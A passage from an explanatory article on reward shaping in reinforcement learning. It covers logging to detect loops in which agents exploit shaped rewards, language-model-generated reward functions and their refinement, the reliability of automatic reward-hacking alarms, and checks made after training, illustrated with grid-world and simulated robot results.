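They tested this on *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare soup. The simulator's built-in shaping gives a reward of 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even if the soup doesn't match an order and is worth nothing on delivery. A language model then used the measurements to repair the reward. To keep the diagnostic from becoming a target, they set it before the search began and chose the final reward by task return alone. In all three tasks, the repaired rewards led to higher task returns than any other design, including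 rewards from the same model without the diagnostic. They caution that the comparison covers only a single step, so an action that looks unproductive may still be part of a good plan.

### During training: keep separate records

The training program should record base return and shaping return separately for every episode, because a combined curve can rise while the agent gets worse at the task. It also helps to record each bonus separately, with a count of how often the agent collected it. A count would have quickly exposed the *Pokémon Red* agent's healing loop.

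The program should also record episode length and success, using a test for success that doesn't depend on the shaped reward. It can detect loops directly by measuring the share of steps that return the agent to a state already visited in that episode. The state should include inventory and anything else that affects later rewards. An agent that circles a 2 × 2 block, turning after each move forward, passes through only eight combinations of position and direction, so 98% of its steps in a 500-step episode would be revisits. Untrained agents also revisit states often, so the warning sign is a share that stays high or rises during training.

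| Shaped return | Success | Episode length | Revisits | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Flat or falling | At the time limit | Many | A rewarded loop, or a bonus for waiting |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Getting shorter | Few | Penalties that make quitting worthwhile |
| Flat | Flat | At the time limit | Many | A local optimum, or a goal the agent has never found |
| Rising | Low but rising | Varies | Falling | Real progress through intermediate steps |

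These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it. Comparing the agent's shaped return with that of the hand-written successful trajectory shows whether the problem is in the reward or the search.

### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now do much of the trial and error themselves. Wang and colleagues tested a system for this in 13 simulated tasks, nine of them grid worlds. In the grid worlds it works as follows:

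1. The language model receives a description of the task and a list of the information its code can read, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying.
2. The model writes a Python function that takes the latest step and returns a shaped reward. The function has a memory that lasts for one episode, so it can give a bonus just once.
3. A program runs the function on dummy inputs and sends any errors back to the model.
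4. An agent trains with the reward for a trial run of 500 episodes.
5. The model receives its own code, the agent's success rate and average reward, and any automatic warnings, and writes a revision. This can happen up to three times.
6. A new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes with the final reward.

One reward function that a model wrote in a single attempt gave 0.02 for every forward step in the key-and-door task DoorKey-8×8. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The loop test could have predicted this. At the experiment's γ of 0.99, walking forever returns about 1 to 2, depending on how often the agent has to turn. Reaching the goal in these grid worlds earns at most 1, so circling was probably the best policy.

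The table shows average success rates over ten training runs. "One attempt" means the model wrote the reward once, without seeing any training results.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | After refinement | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
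| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Generated rewards helped most where the task had clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key. In FourRooms, which has no such steps, agents without shaping did best. Their lead over agents trained with the hand-written reward is too large to be due to chance, though their lead over agents trained with the refined reward could be.

In DoorKey-8×8, a single attempt at generating a reward tended to produce either a very good one or a useless one. Wang and colleagues trained agents from five different starting points with each of five generated rewards. They estimate that the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in success, though the uncertainty range extends down to 66%.

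Refinement can fix a reward function with a repeated bonus, as one series of revisions shows. The first function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. At γ = 0.99, holding the key forever is worth 1, as much as reaching the goal. The agent succeeded in 29% of the trial episodes. The model then removed the repeated bonus, and success rose to 67% in the next trial and 78% in the one after. The final reward used one-time bonuses and a penalty for staying still too long, and the agent trained with it succeeded 99% of the time.

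Other systems generate several rewards at once, train an agent with each and revise the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published systems on simulated robot tasks and tested 30 of the design choices behind such systems. Only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback to the model and judging a reward by task success.

One of the six systems, CARD, automates the trajectory check. It stores successes and failures from earlier rounds and trains an agent with a new reward only if that reward scores the successes higher. But the check can't begin until some agent has succeeded, and it can miss a loop that no agent has tried yet.

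### How far to trust an automatic alarm

Wang and colleagues' main alarm warns the model of possible reward hacking when the average shaped reward in a trial run exceeds 0.5 while success is below 20%. An agent stuck in a rewarded loop produces this pattern, but so does one that is learning properly and hasn't reached the goal yet. If picking up a key and opening a door each earn 0.3, an agent that reliably does both but never finishes will set off the alarm.

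They suspect that such false positives led the model to change rewards that were working. When they removed the alarm, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. That rise could be chance, because the 100% average comes from only three runs and results in this task varied widely. In the same experiment, success fell from 71% to 18% when they removed a different warning, even though that warning could never have appeared in trials of 500 episodes. Repeats of the full system with its usual settings averaged from 35% to 87%.

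Adjusting the alarm's threshold didn't solve the problem. When the threshold went from 0.3 to 1.0, average success rose from 80% to 99% in DoorKey-8×8 but fell from 74% to 48% in KeyCorridor. Each average comes from at most five runs.

The evidence of false alarms is much stronger for two simulated running robots. The alarm compares reward with success, but the robots' tasks don't define success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was about 2,000. The alarm went off in every round, and the model kept removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the alarm with a check for falling or stagnant returns, which stopped the false warnings but didn't clearly improve the robots' performance.

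Longer trial runs may make the feedback more reliable. In KeyCorridor, final success averaged 49% with trials of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. In DoorKey-8×8, the averages at the same lengths were 67%, 100% and 98%, and the 67% average was low because one run failed completely. Each average covers three runs, so the best length is uncertain, but a designer with a hard task has reason to try longer trials before revising a reward.

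Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes, even without automatic warnings. When the model was given only the success rate and average reward and asked for a better reward, its revisions led to 11.5% success in KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of mistakes to avoid raised this to 70.7%, compared with 86.7% for the full system with automatic warnings.

Wang and colleagues then gave the model the same advice and a full description of the interface before its first attempt. They compared that first reward with the refined version, using three language models on two tasks. Refinement changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and no gain was statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons. With ten runs per comparison, they could have missed a moderate benefit.

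Generating several rewards and keeping the best is a strong alternative to refinement with warnings. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, a search that tried two rewards, revised the better one twice and kept the best result averaged 98.4% in DoorKey-8×8, against 94.6% for refinement with warnings. In KeyCorridor, it averaged 61.7% against 46.5%. Neither difference is statistically clear. A practical starting point is therefore to warn about known mistakes in the first prompt, especially giving the same bonus more than once, and to test more than one reward.

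### After training: watch the agent and remove the bonus

An agent can earn a high task score and still behave badly. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors watched videos of agents trained with generated rewards. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 agents scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote simple policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. The benchmark's reward was therefore at fault, and scoring the same policies before training would have revealed the problem.

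Watching the agent can also miss problems. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so the designer has to log it. Human ratings of whether the agent had completed the task correlated well with benchmark scores for simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but poorly for the humanoid (0.26).

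If an agent does something odd, the designer can test whether the reward encourages it. Knox and colleagues recommend making the smallest edit to the recorded trajectory that removes the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the return of the edited trajectory with that of the original. For a circling agent, this means cutting out a lap. If the original scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole.

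Finally, the designer should train agents without the bonus and compare them with the shaped agents on base return or success. In LavaGap, refinement raised the success rate of shaped agents from 38% to 54%, but agents without shaping reached 64%. The comparison should use several runs of each kind, because the result of a single run may be due to luck.

Both sides also need the same total training, including any trial runs used to design the reward. Agents trained to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, averaged a return of 525 with a refined reward, against 453 for agents that trained for 1,000 episodes on the robot's standard reward. But refinement had used up to 600 more episodes in trial runs, and agents that trained for 1,600 episodes on the standard reward averaged 882. In DoorKey-8×8, by contrast, extending training from 3,000 to 4,500 episodes only raised the success rate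 without shaping from 2.3% to 4.7%, so extra training can't explain the gain from the generated rewards.
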